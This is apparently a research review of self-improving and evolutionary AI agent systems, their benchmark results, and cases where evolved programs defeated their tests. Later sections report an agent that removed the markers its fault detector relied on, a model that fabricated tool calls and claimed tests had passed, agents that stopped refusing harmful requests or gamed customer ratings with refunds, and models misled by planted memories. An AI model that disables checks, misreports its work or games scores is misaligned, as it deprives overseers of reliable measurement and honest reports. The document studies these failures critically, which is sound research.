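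1. The archive holds every working agent so far, beginning with the first.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It writes a proposal for one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
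4. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in total.
6. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

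where *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a value of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves 20% gets 0.047. But once the better agent has nine children, its value falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. This keeps a single successful family from taking over the search.

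Zhang and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench, in which agents fix real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% with the first agent to 50.0% with the best one. For Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the sample used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so some of the gain on the sample was due to luck or specialisation.

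The changes behind these gains were ordinary software engineering. Agents acquired an editing tool that could display selected lines and replace part of a file without overwriting the rest. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored worse than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A search that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

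### How much self-editing adds

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better agents were also better at making further improvements, which cannot be inferred from a rising score alone. In one version of the experiment, the first agent made every edit. Agents could still become better programmers, but their skill never affected later edits. Other versions changed how the search chose parents.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
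|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the complete system, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement needed no recursion. The complete system's additional gains of 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot are evidence for the second step in Good's chain, in which an improved system is better at finding further improvements. About 51% of the agents that the complete system generated could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit.

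One weakness of the comparison is that the complete run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while each main comparison run cost about $10,000. Nobody knows how well the simpler version would have done with twice the money, although its gains had already tapered off. Luck is a less likely explanation on Polyglot, where three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but a fair test would repeat the comparison runs too.

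The best agent from SWE-bench also worked with models it had not evolved with. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent, and with o3-mini it solved 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. It also doubled the first agent's score on the full Polyglot benchmark, to 28.9%. The best agent from Polyglot, which evolved with o3-mini, did much less well with other models. Zhang and colleagues count its results as generalisation, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet it beat the first agent by only about one point, or about three tasks out of 225. The first agent already solved 32.0% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the evolved code may mostly have compensated for difficulties that o3-mini had and Claude did not.

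### Choosing parents by their descendants

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Selection in Avida likewise favoured programs for their current performance, without regard to what their descendants could achieve.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues built in 2025, is meant to correct this by scoring each potential parent on the share of attempted tasks that it and all its descendants have solved. Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants 2 of 20, while agent B has solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 14 of 20. A has the better individual score, 60% to 40%, but B and its descendants have solved 18 of 30 tasks, compared with 8 of 30 for A and its descendants. The machine would usually choose B as the next parent. The choice is partly random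 and allows for more uncertainty when an agent and its descendants have attempted few tasks, so a promising but barely tested branch can still be chosen.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem behind the method, which states that under certain assumptions, a search with access to the true value of this family measure could simulate the original Gödel machine. A real search has to estimate the value from existing descendants, so its estimate for a newly created agent is based only on that agent's own results.

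The Huxley-Gödel Machine also needs less testing, because it assigns tasks to agents one at a time. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) limited it to 200 task attempts and 24 new agents, or about eight attempts per agent. With 60 tasks per agent, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 200 attempts would have been enough to test three agents.

The agents in that comparison ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on a Polyglot sample from 50.8% to 77.9%, and on SWE-bench from 68.3% to 73.3%, a gain of three tasks out of 60. The agent evolved on Polyglot did slightly worse than the first agent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs, and slightly better on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred better to other models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it solved 70.0% of the same tasks, compared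 with 45.0% for the first agent. These scores come from a team that used the machine as a baseline for its own system.

### Mutation and crossover when a language model writes the change

In these systems, a model creates a mutation by reading the record of a failed attempt, guessing what was wrong with the agent, and writing new code. The change can be much larger than Holland's single flipped symbol. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) report that their system produced its best SWE-bench agent after eight rounds of changes that added 9,663 lines of code, or about 1,200 per round.

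A single failure often has several possible explanations. Suppose a task requires five abilities and the agent lacks one. Choosing an ability at random gives the editor a 20% chance of working on the right one. If the agent fails a second task for the same reason, and the two tasks share only two required abilities, the editor can choose between those two, and its chance rises to 50%. Liu and colleagues therefore give the editor two records to compare, which can come from the same agent on different tasks or from agents in different families on the same task.

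Liu and colleagues call the second kind of comparison hybridization, which is the closest these systems come to crossover. The model analyzes the other agent's behavior, identifies what it did better, and writes new code to give the target agent the same ability. Because no code is spliced from one agent into another, this avoids the problem of borrowed parts that do not fit. The process resembles imitation more than sexual reproduction, since the child has a single parent and takes only an idea from the other agent.

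Liu and colleagues removed each kind of comparison in turn on the Polyglot sample. The first row is for the ordinary Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither kind.

| Records available to the editor | Score after evolution |
|---|---|
| One failure only | 77.9% |
| One failure, or two tasks by the same agent | 74.6% |
| One failure, or the same task by two agents | 79.7% |
| All of these | 93.2% |

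The first three scores differ by at most three tasks in a sample of about 60, so either kind of comparison alone made almost no difference. Using both apparently added 15 points. The two may work only in combination, or the best run may have been lucky. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs. Their mathematical model predicts that each kind of comparison helps on its own if the evidence is sound and the editor uses it correctly.

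The evolved agent's improvement carried over to other coding tasks without further changes. It solved 26.7% of a sample from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 16.7% for the first agent, and 55.0% of a multilingual sample, compared with 41.7%.

Weng and colleagues' system shares information more widely among agents. It selects two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and solve different tasks from the rest. Each parent then receives the other's code changes, a record of a failed task, and the result, and uses this shared record to modify itself. In an ordinary tree of agents, a useful tool discovered in one branch never reaches the others. Of nine important tools that appeared during the search, the best group-evolved agent had eight. The best agent from a comparison system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine had five, and the other four had died out in separate branches.

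After both systems had produced the same number of agents, the group-evolved system had reached 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for the other, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. Both systems used the same models, so these differences are good evidence that sharing helps. The improvement from start to finish, such as the rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench, is much weaker evidence that evolution helps. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, so part of the rise came from a better model that people supplied. However, the best agent outperformed the first agent when Weng and colleagues tried both with several GPT and Claude models.

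Sharing also sped up repairs. When the researchers deliberately put a bug into an agent, fixing the bug took an average of 1.4 rounds if the agent could consult a working relative, and five rounds if it worked alone.

### Making the editor editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at editing its own code as its programming skill improves, but selecting an agent for writing poetry would not improve its editing in this way. *Hyperagents* gives this example and proposes a more general design. Each candidate contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which reads the archive and writes changes. Both are part of the same program, so the meta agent can rewrite itself.

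On Polyglot this brought no advantage. The new design rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, and the Darwin Gödel Machine from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers then selected agents on two tasks where programming skill counts for less. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times. The table gives the median scores on tests that the search had not used:

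| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The new design did significantly better than every other version except the one people had adapted by hand. Self-modification therefore replaced some human engineering but did not clearly surpass it. The zeros for paper decisions also exaggerate the improvement. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, whereas random guessing would have scored about 0.5.

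A further experiment tested whether evolution had produced a better improver. Meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, and that could no longer change themselves, were used to improve agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the original meta agent had improved the median test score by 0.0 and the evolved ones by 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave almost the same gain, 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100.

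This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a search can improve how it searches and that the improvement carries over to new problems. The evolved meta agents had added records of past scores and notes on what had worked, which would be useful for almost any task. But every starting agent again scored about zero, and the original task agent did so because its output was in the wrong format. Part of the evolved meta agents' advantage may be that they were better at noticing and fixing such faults.

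### Evolving the evaluator, and searching without a benchmark

A search has to score its candidates, but many tasks have no benchmark. For example, researchers can test an AI reviewer against the acceptance decisions that conferences publish, but they have no such record for scoring a paper that an AI has just written.

Iacob and colleagues use a test for reviewers to make up for the lack of one for writers. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves reviewers and writers together. During each period, one reviewer stays unchanged and scores all the writers, while new reviewers compete on a fixed set of papers with known human decisions. If a new reviewer does better than the current one, it takes over at the end of the period. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers are not comparable.

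Replacement decisions rely on measurements that contain errors. If each reviewer's measured accuracy is within *η* of its true accuracy on the fixed set, the new reviewer can be at most 2*η* less accurate than the old one. If *η* is three percentage points, for example, an apparent improvement could be a loss of up to six points. A larger set of human decisions reduces these errors.

A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writers' papers, compared with 21.8% of the baseline's. This shows that a search can make progress on a task without benchmark scores, but the evidence that the papers improved is weak because AI systems also judged them in the final test. The method still depends on people, because their past decisions determine which reviewers survive. In a similar experiment with mathematical proofs, human grades on Olympiad problems determined which graders survived, and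 the graders then scored the proof writers.

An evolving evaluator can help even when a benchmark exists. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests. They compared this with a system that kept its evaluation fixed and combined the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents with the editable meta agents from *Hyperagents*. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with reasoning effort set to "low" for the programming agents. The table shows how the best agents did on tasks the searches had not used, including at settings neither agent evolved with.

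| Reasoning setting | Astra in a standard scaffold | Evolved with a fixed evaluator | Evolved with an evolving reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At the low reasoning setting, the agent evolved with a reviewer beat the standard scaffold by 13.3 points. Its lead fell to 8.9 points at the medium setting and 2.7 at the high one. The agent evolved with a fixed evaluator did no better than the standard scaffold at the high setting. Good scaffolds and extra reasoning seem to correct many of the same mistakes.

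Researchers can also change the test without using an AI evaluator. Iacob and colleagues had agents design rewards for a walking robot and, after the first period, put larger and larger obstacles in its path. They then asked the agents for rewards that would teach the robot to jump. All five searches with obstacles succeeded, compared with three of five without them, and their average score was 19% higher.

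### Selecting agents for AI research

For recursive self-improvement to speed up AI development, agents must get better at AI research, not just at repairing software. AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, selects agents for their research ability. Its candidates train models, devise algorithms for difficult optimisation problems, and improve other agents' scaffolds. Each candidate gets a fixed amount of money per task, so it cannot score higher by spending more. It sees a public score while it works, but the search grades its solution on private data.

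In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had developed a research agent over two years that scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs of the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final one alternates between five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also no longer puts its entire history into every prompt, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the outside benchmarks. The agent acquired a rule to avoid solutions with lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed the rule on completed runs, it never changed which solution the agent selected. The rule had spread alongside more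 useful changes, as neutral mutations do in bacteria.

The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-built agent on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. One of these was to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any in the search. The evolved agents found the same kind of improvement in all three attempts, while the first agent and Weco's agent each found a comparable one at most once. But the best agent at step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, including the weather task, so the later rewrites raised the grade used for selection without improving performance on every benchmark. Since Weco developed both the search and the human-built agent, an independent comparison would make the result more convincing.

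### Whether the gains speed up or level off

Benchmark scores are a poor measure of acceleration because they cannot exceed 100%, so even an agent whose ability to improve was growing quickly would appear to slow down near the top. The curves still give some evidence. On DeepSWE, the search with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents, while the one with an evolving reviewer continued to improve. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reviews self-improving agents, including the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which edits its own full codebase, and records a negative result called "agent framework saturation". The name suggests that changes to the scaffold eventually stop helping.

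Weng and colleagues report that their group-evolving system improved faster in the middle and late stages than the system without sharing. They suggest that by then the archive held more ideas to combine. But the search also began using the stronger model late, and a better model may make better use of shared records, so the faster improvement is not good evidence that the process accelerates by itself.

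In AIDE², the accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and none of the last 14 proposals succeeded. If each improvement had made the next one easier to find, the gaps between them should have shrunk, but they were 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps. Seven rewrites are too few to rule out a slow acceleration, and improvements get harder to find as an agent gets better. The run was also a poor test of whether improvements compound, because Weco's human-built agent, not the agent being improved, proposed all 99 rewrites.

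The researchers tested compounding separately by putting the best agent from step 47 in charge of the search. That agent and Weco's each made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The evolved agent reached an average grade of 0.780 and Weco's reached 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and Weco's after about 40, which would be a large gain in speed if it held up. The researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent made only three runs and the results varied widely between runs.

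In a longer test reported in *Hyperagents*, agents that had already evolved on tasks involving papers and robots spent 200 rounds improving at mathematics grading and reached a median score of 0.640. Agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier self-improvement evidently gave a large advantage after 50 rounds, when the original meta agent could not change itself, but it made little difference to the level that fully self-modifying agents eventually reached. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

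None of these experiments can provide a value for the exponent *r* from the theory section. That would require measuring how quickly each generation improves its successors at equal cost, over many generations and with enough repeated runs to distinguish a trend from chance. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs $22,000 and one run of the group-evolving system costs $13,000, so few university groups could afford enough runs.

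### How recursive the systems are

How recursive each system is depends mainly on who writes the edits and on which parts of the search the agents cannot reach.

| System | Who writes the edits | Main parts that stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE², main run | A human-built agent | The editing agent, the tasks and the rule for accepting rewrites |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The parent agent | The diagnosis of failures, the choice of parents and the benchmark |
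| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The parent agent | The choice of parents and the benchmark |
| Group-Evolving Agents | The parent agents, with shared records | The choice of parents and the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | A meta agent that can rewrite itself | The choice of parents, the tasks and the scoring |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | A meta agent that can rewrite itself | The scoring code and the human or objective answers that test evaluators |

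Of these experiments, the main run of AIDE² is the least recursive, despite the paper's title. It resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent made every edit. Only a later test of AIDE² made the process recursive, by putting an evolved agent in charge. The Darwin and Huxley machines and the group-evolving system are recursive in one respect, because agents inherit changes that can make them better editors. *Hyperagents* also lets agents change how they decide what to edit and, in preliminary experiments, how parents are chosen. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets part of the scoring evolve as well, so it comes closest to a search that can change everything about itself.

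None of these systems changes the language model's weights, although most of the reasoning happens in the model. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that would rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but they left this for future work because of the computing it would take. On DeepSWE, switching the OpenAI model from low to high reasoning raised the standard scaffold's score by 14.2 points, slightly more than the 13.3 points that the best scaffold from the evolutionary search added at the low setting.

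## Experiments in which evolved programs defeat the test they were selected by

A score can rise without any improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. The learning rule (0.1, 0.45) in the first section got the best score in its population because its weight happened to be passing the target at the moment of the test. Real experiments have produced many similar results, some in programs only a few dozen instructions long.

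### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a virtual computer he built that is populated by programs that copy themselves. The programs compete for processor time and for space in a memory of 60,000 instructions, and those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Tierra has no fitness function. Its virtual processors occasionally make errors, which mutate the programs.

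Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions, so the memory can hold at most 750 copies. The ancestor locates its own beginning and end, reserves a block of memory, and runs a copy procedure that fills the block with a copy of itself.

To run the copy procedure, the program has to find it. In most machine languages, a jump instruction contains the numerical address of its destination. In Tierra it contains a short pattern, and the processor searches outwards in both directions for the nearest matching pattern. According to Ray (1995), 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions do nothing except form these patterns, which mark 12 places in the program.

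The best-known parasite to evolve in Tierra has 45 instructions. It has lost the copy procedure but still has the instruction that calls it. The search for the matching pattern finds nothing inside the parasite and continues into a neighbouring program. The parasite's processor then runs the neighbour's copy procedure, which produces another parasite. Tierra stops programs from writing in each other's memory, but not from running each other's code. The parasite copies 45 instructions instead of its host's 80, so it can reproduce faster, but only while a host is within range of the search.

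Some hosts later became immune to parasites, and hyper-parasites evolved that exploited the parasites. The University of Delaware's magazine *Messenger* reports that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor. These programs did not defeat Ray's purpose, because he had hoped for diversity, but he told the magazine that he "had no idea" so many types would appear.

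Tierra shows that selection for copying can favour programs that rely on other programs to copy themselves, even if nobody designs them to. It is weak evidence about ordinary software, because Ray designed its language to make programs tolerate random changes. He also kept the programs inside a virtual computer, partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might become hard-to-eradicate viruses. Outside the virtual computer, Tierra's programs are only data and cannot run.

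### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Tierra inspired Avida, the virtual world in which Clune and colleagues studied mutation rates. Unlike Tierra, Avida runs programs faster when they perform tasks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, who wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To study this separately from the benefit of performing tasks, he tried to prevent any mutation from making an organism copy itself faster.

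He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest, so copying rates should never have risen.

The organisms' replication rates stayed constant at first but later rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that some had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They seemed not to reproduce at all in the test, so the system let them through. In the main environment, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

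Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main one, so organisms could no longer distinguish the two. This helped, but copying rates still rose because some organisms performed the useful tasks only part of the time, at random. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test.

That gamble can pay off because the system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, but the extra speed lasted. Suppose 100 such mutants arise, 50 pass the test, and each survivor leaves 1.5 offspring in the time an ordinary organism leaves one. After two generations, the 50 survivors have about 112 descendants, whereas 100 ordinary organisms would have 100.

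Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that was about to replicate faster than its ancestors had. This worked because it measured organisms in the environment where they reproduced, so doing badly in a separate test no longer helped them.

The test removed every mutant that was visibly faster, but not those that were faster only when the test could not detect it. These programs evolved this behavior without representing an experimenter or a plan to deceive one. The philosopher Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a Darwinian explanation of deception requires deceptiveness to be heritable and to bring an advantage over many generations. Ofria's organisms meet this condition, but they are far simpler than any AI agent, and this was a single experiment.

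### Exploited simulators and scores

Programs can also get high scores through errors in a simulator. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The software controls the pressure on two drums attached to a cable that the aircraft catches. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The evolved programs applied a force so large that the number did not fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

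GenProg repairs faulty software by genetic programming. Its fitness function counts how many tests a repaired program passes. When researchers asked it to repair a sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that passed these tests by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

In another experiment with GenProg, programs scored better the more closely their output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program perfect marks. The deletion gave that program no advantage, so selection did not favour it, but the search could no longer distinguish working programs from broken ones.

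Correcting the score can lead to a new exploit. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. This time some creatures evolved into long poles with a heavy top. They fell over head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved their scores nearly tenfold without any jumping.

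In an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, evolved networks passed a test of learning without learning which objects were food. The simulated agents received rewards for eating food and punishments for eating poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, so that agents would have to learn this within their lifetimes, but they always presented food and poison alternately. Networks evolved that ignored nearly all their sensory input and did the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward, which let them eat at the right times without identifying the object. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

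Lehman and colleagues asked other researchers for anecdotes and selected 32 of the 90 they received, so their collection cannot show how often evolutionary searches go wrong. Some of the 32 describe legitimate solutions that nobody had expected. The collection probably makes exploits look more common than they are, because uneventful searches do not make good anecdotes, but it also leaves out any exploits that nobody noticed.

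### Why selection favours such tricks

Selection acts on the score, whatever the researchers intended it to measure. Suppose that candidates leave copies in proportion to their scores and that the copies inherit their traits. The average of any trait *z* then changes in one generation as follows:

change in average *z* = Cov(*s*, *z*) / average *s*

Here *s* is the score, and Cov(*s*, *z*) is the covariance, which is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to score higher. The formula leaves out new mutations.

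Now suppose that the score is the sum of *q*, the quality that the researchers want, and *x*, the points that a candidate gains from a flaw in the test. The following population starts with equal numbers of three candidates:

| Candidate | Quality *q* | Points from the flaw *x* | Score *s* | Share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 28.6% |
| B | 55 | 0 | 55 | 31.4% |
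| C | 40 | 30 | 70 | 40.0% |

After one generation, the average score has risen from 58.3 to 59.6, but the average quality has fallen from 48.3 to 47.6. If nothing else changes, C eventually takes over the whole population, and researchers who look only at the score see steady progress while quality falls to 40.

This happens only if the trick is heritable. A candidate that gains 30 points by luck will leave more copies, but the copies will not inherit its luck. The trick must also raise a candidate's score relative to others, which is why selection did not favour the program that deleted the answer files.

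A search may find an exploit before a real solution because the exploit is often simpler, as Lehman and colleagues point out. For example, a creature that only has to fall over needs a tall body, which is simpler than the coordinated movements needed to jump. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

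The same formula applies to traits that the score does not measure. If a trait has no effect on the score, the covariance is zero on average and selection does not preserve the trait, as when Lenski's mutator bacteria lost the ability to live on some foods. If candidates without the trait score slightly better, selection will remove it. An AI agent could lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests in either of these ways.

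### An agent that hid the fault it was supposed to fix

Zhang and colleagues found an exploit of this kind in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its input was very long, the machine's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had not run any. The researchers used the machine to search for an agent without this fault.

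Each agent attempted three programming tasks, each worth up to two points. It could earn up to one point for avoiding imaginary tool use, and up to one more if the model then used real tools every time it ran. To detect imaginary tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever a tool really ran. If a marker appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call.

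Over 150 iterations, the search found two promising agents. One averaged 1.67 points per task, and its lineage had made real progress, for example by removing invented tool results from the model's output. The other averaged the full two points after only two modifications. Despite an instruction not to change the markers, it had removed them from its records, so the detector found nothing even though the fault was still there.

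The edit replaced the markers with a more structured record of tool use, so the model that wrote it may have been tidying the code rather than trying to cheat. Selection would favour the edit either way because it raised the score. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that such exploits were more frequent when the agents could see it.

This case shows that an agent can raise its score by disabling part of the measurement, but not how often this happens. Selection also played a smaller role than in Ofria's Avida case, where the trick had to arise from random mutations. Here, a language model wrote the change in a single edit, and the search only had to keep it. In the machine's main experiments, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

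### Agents that became less safe as they improved

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents lose safety when they improve themselves at other tasks. They call self-improvement "misevolution" when it goes wrong in unintended and possibly harmful ways. Their agents changed themselves by retraining their model, storing memories, acquiring tools, or reorganising the sequence of steps in which they use the model (their workflow).

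The workflow experiment is the closest to evolutionary search. A system called AFlow started with a workflow that asked a model for one answer, then made changes and tested them on programming exercises. After 20 rounds, Shao and colleagues asked the best workflow to write malicious code, and it complied much more often than the original.

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers independently and had the model choose between them. The model tended to choose the most detailed answer, which can be the most dangerous one when the request is harmful. In one example, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

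In the memory experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent summarised what had worked in its past attempts to repair software. After three rounds, the researchers put these summaries in its prompt and gave it the same kind of harmful requests. The table also shows the results when the researchers warned SE-Agent to treat its memories as references only and told the workflow to consider safety when choosing an answer.

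| System and model | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, Qwen2.5-72B | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow, Qwen2.5-72B | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

SE-Agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but successful attacks rose by only 20, because in a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The warnings helped somewhat, but neither system became as safe as it was at the start.

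AFlow selected workflows by their coding scores, which did not measure whether they refused harmful requests, so the drop in refusals is what one would expect if selection ignored safety. But comparing the first workflow with the best one cannot prove that selection caused the drop. Researchers would also need to run a search that kept workflows at random. If refusals fell just as far in that search, the workflows' extra steps would explain the drop. Selection may have had even less to do with SE-Agent's drop, since a prompt full of coding advice might lead a model to treat a harmful request as another coding problem.

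All the models that Shao and colleagues tested also became less safe after retraining with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. In two models measured every ten steps over 200 steps, the share of safe responses declined gradually. Additional safety training raised this share from 59.5% to 62.75% in one model, still below its original level.

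The drop in safety may come from the training itself rather than from the model choosing its own problems. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of the field, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) note that a model people retrain for a particular purpose can also become more capable while refusing less reliably. Shao and colleagues found that safety fell even when the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

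In another experiment, an agent came to pursue the wrong measure without any change to its model. The agent, which did simulated customer service, stored its past conversations and their ratings, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. Then it refunded a customer who had made an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

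To study this systematically, the researchers wrote misleading memories for 40 situations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the memories in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, a model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot. None of the models behaved unsafely without the memories. The experiment therefore shows that bad memories can cause harm, but because people wrote them, it doesn't show how often an agent would acquire them by itself.

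The tool experiment provides less evidence about change over time. Agents that built a tool for one task and reused it in a situation where security mattered acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The researchers reported no comparable figure for agents that did not make their own tools, so the experiment cannot show whether toolmaking made agents less safe.

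Agents were also poor at rejecting malicious code hidden in popular software projects. The best model refused only 7.28% of 371 samples. When the researchers told it to check whether a project was safe, it refused 69.0%. Much of the original failure therefore came from the model not checking, rather than from a gradual loss of safety.

Gong and colleagues explain when an isolated failure becomes an evolutionary one. Suppose two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, receives a high score and uses it again. Developers later train a new model on the second agent's work. Only the second agent's shortcut can spread through selection and inheritance. The survey also cites newer research on harmful memories, including EAL-Bench, a benchmark that links false memories of having permission to unauthorised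 actions.

Several descendants of an agent may share a fault without having inherited it. If they all use the same language model, for example, each could have developed it independently. To establish that a fault was inherited, researchers have to trace a particular memory, skill or edit from one version to the next. Zhang and colleagues could do this for the missing markers because their archive records every change an agent makes to its code.

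## Observation: how far AI developers have automated their own improvement

AI companies now use AI to build the next versions of their own models, on a far larger scale than any of the experiments described so far. By the companies' own figures, AI does a large and fast-growing part of this work. The best-documented contribution from evolutionary search is much smaller, a cut of about 1% in the training time of Google's Gemini models.

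Comparisons are difficult because people define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, note that some people apply it to any case where a model contributes to its own improvement. Others require full autonomy or faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says no such system exists yet.

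### AlphaEvolve and the model it runs on

AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs, with a language model in place of random mutation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a cycle with four steps:

1. A sampler takes programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Two versions of Gemini propose changes. Gemini Flash is faster and supplies a wide range of ideas, while the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies more considered ones.
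3. An evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The new programs go into the database, where an evolutionary algorithm decides which ones to use in later prompts.

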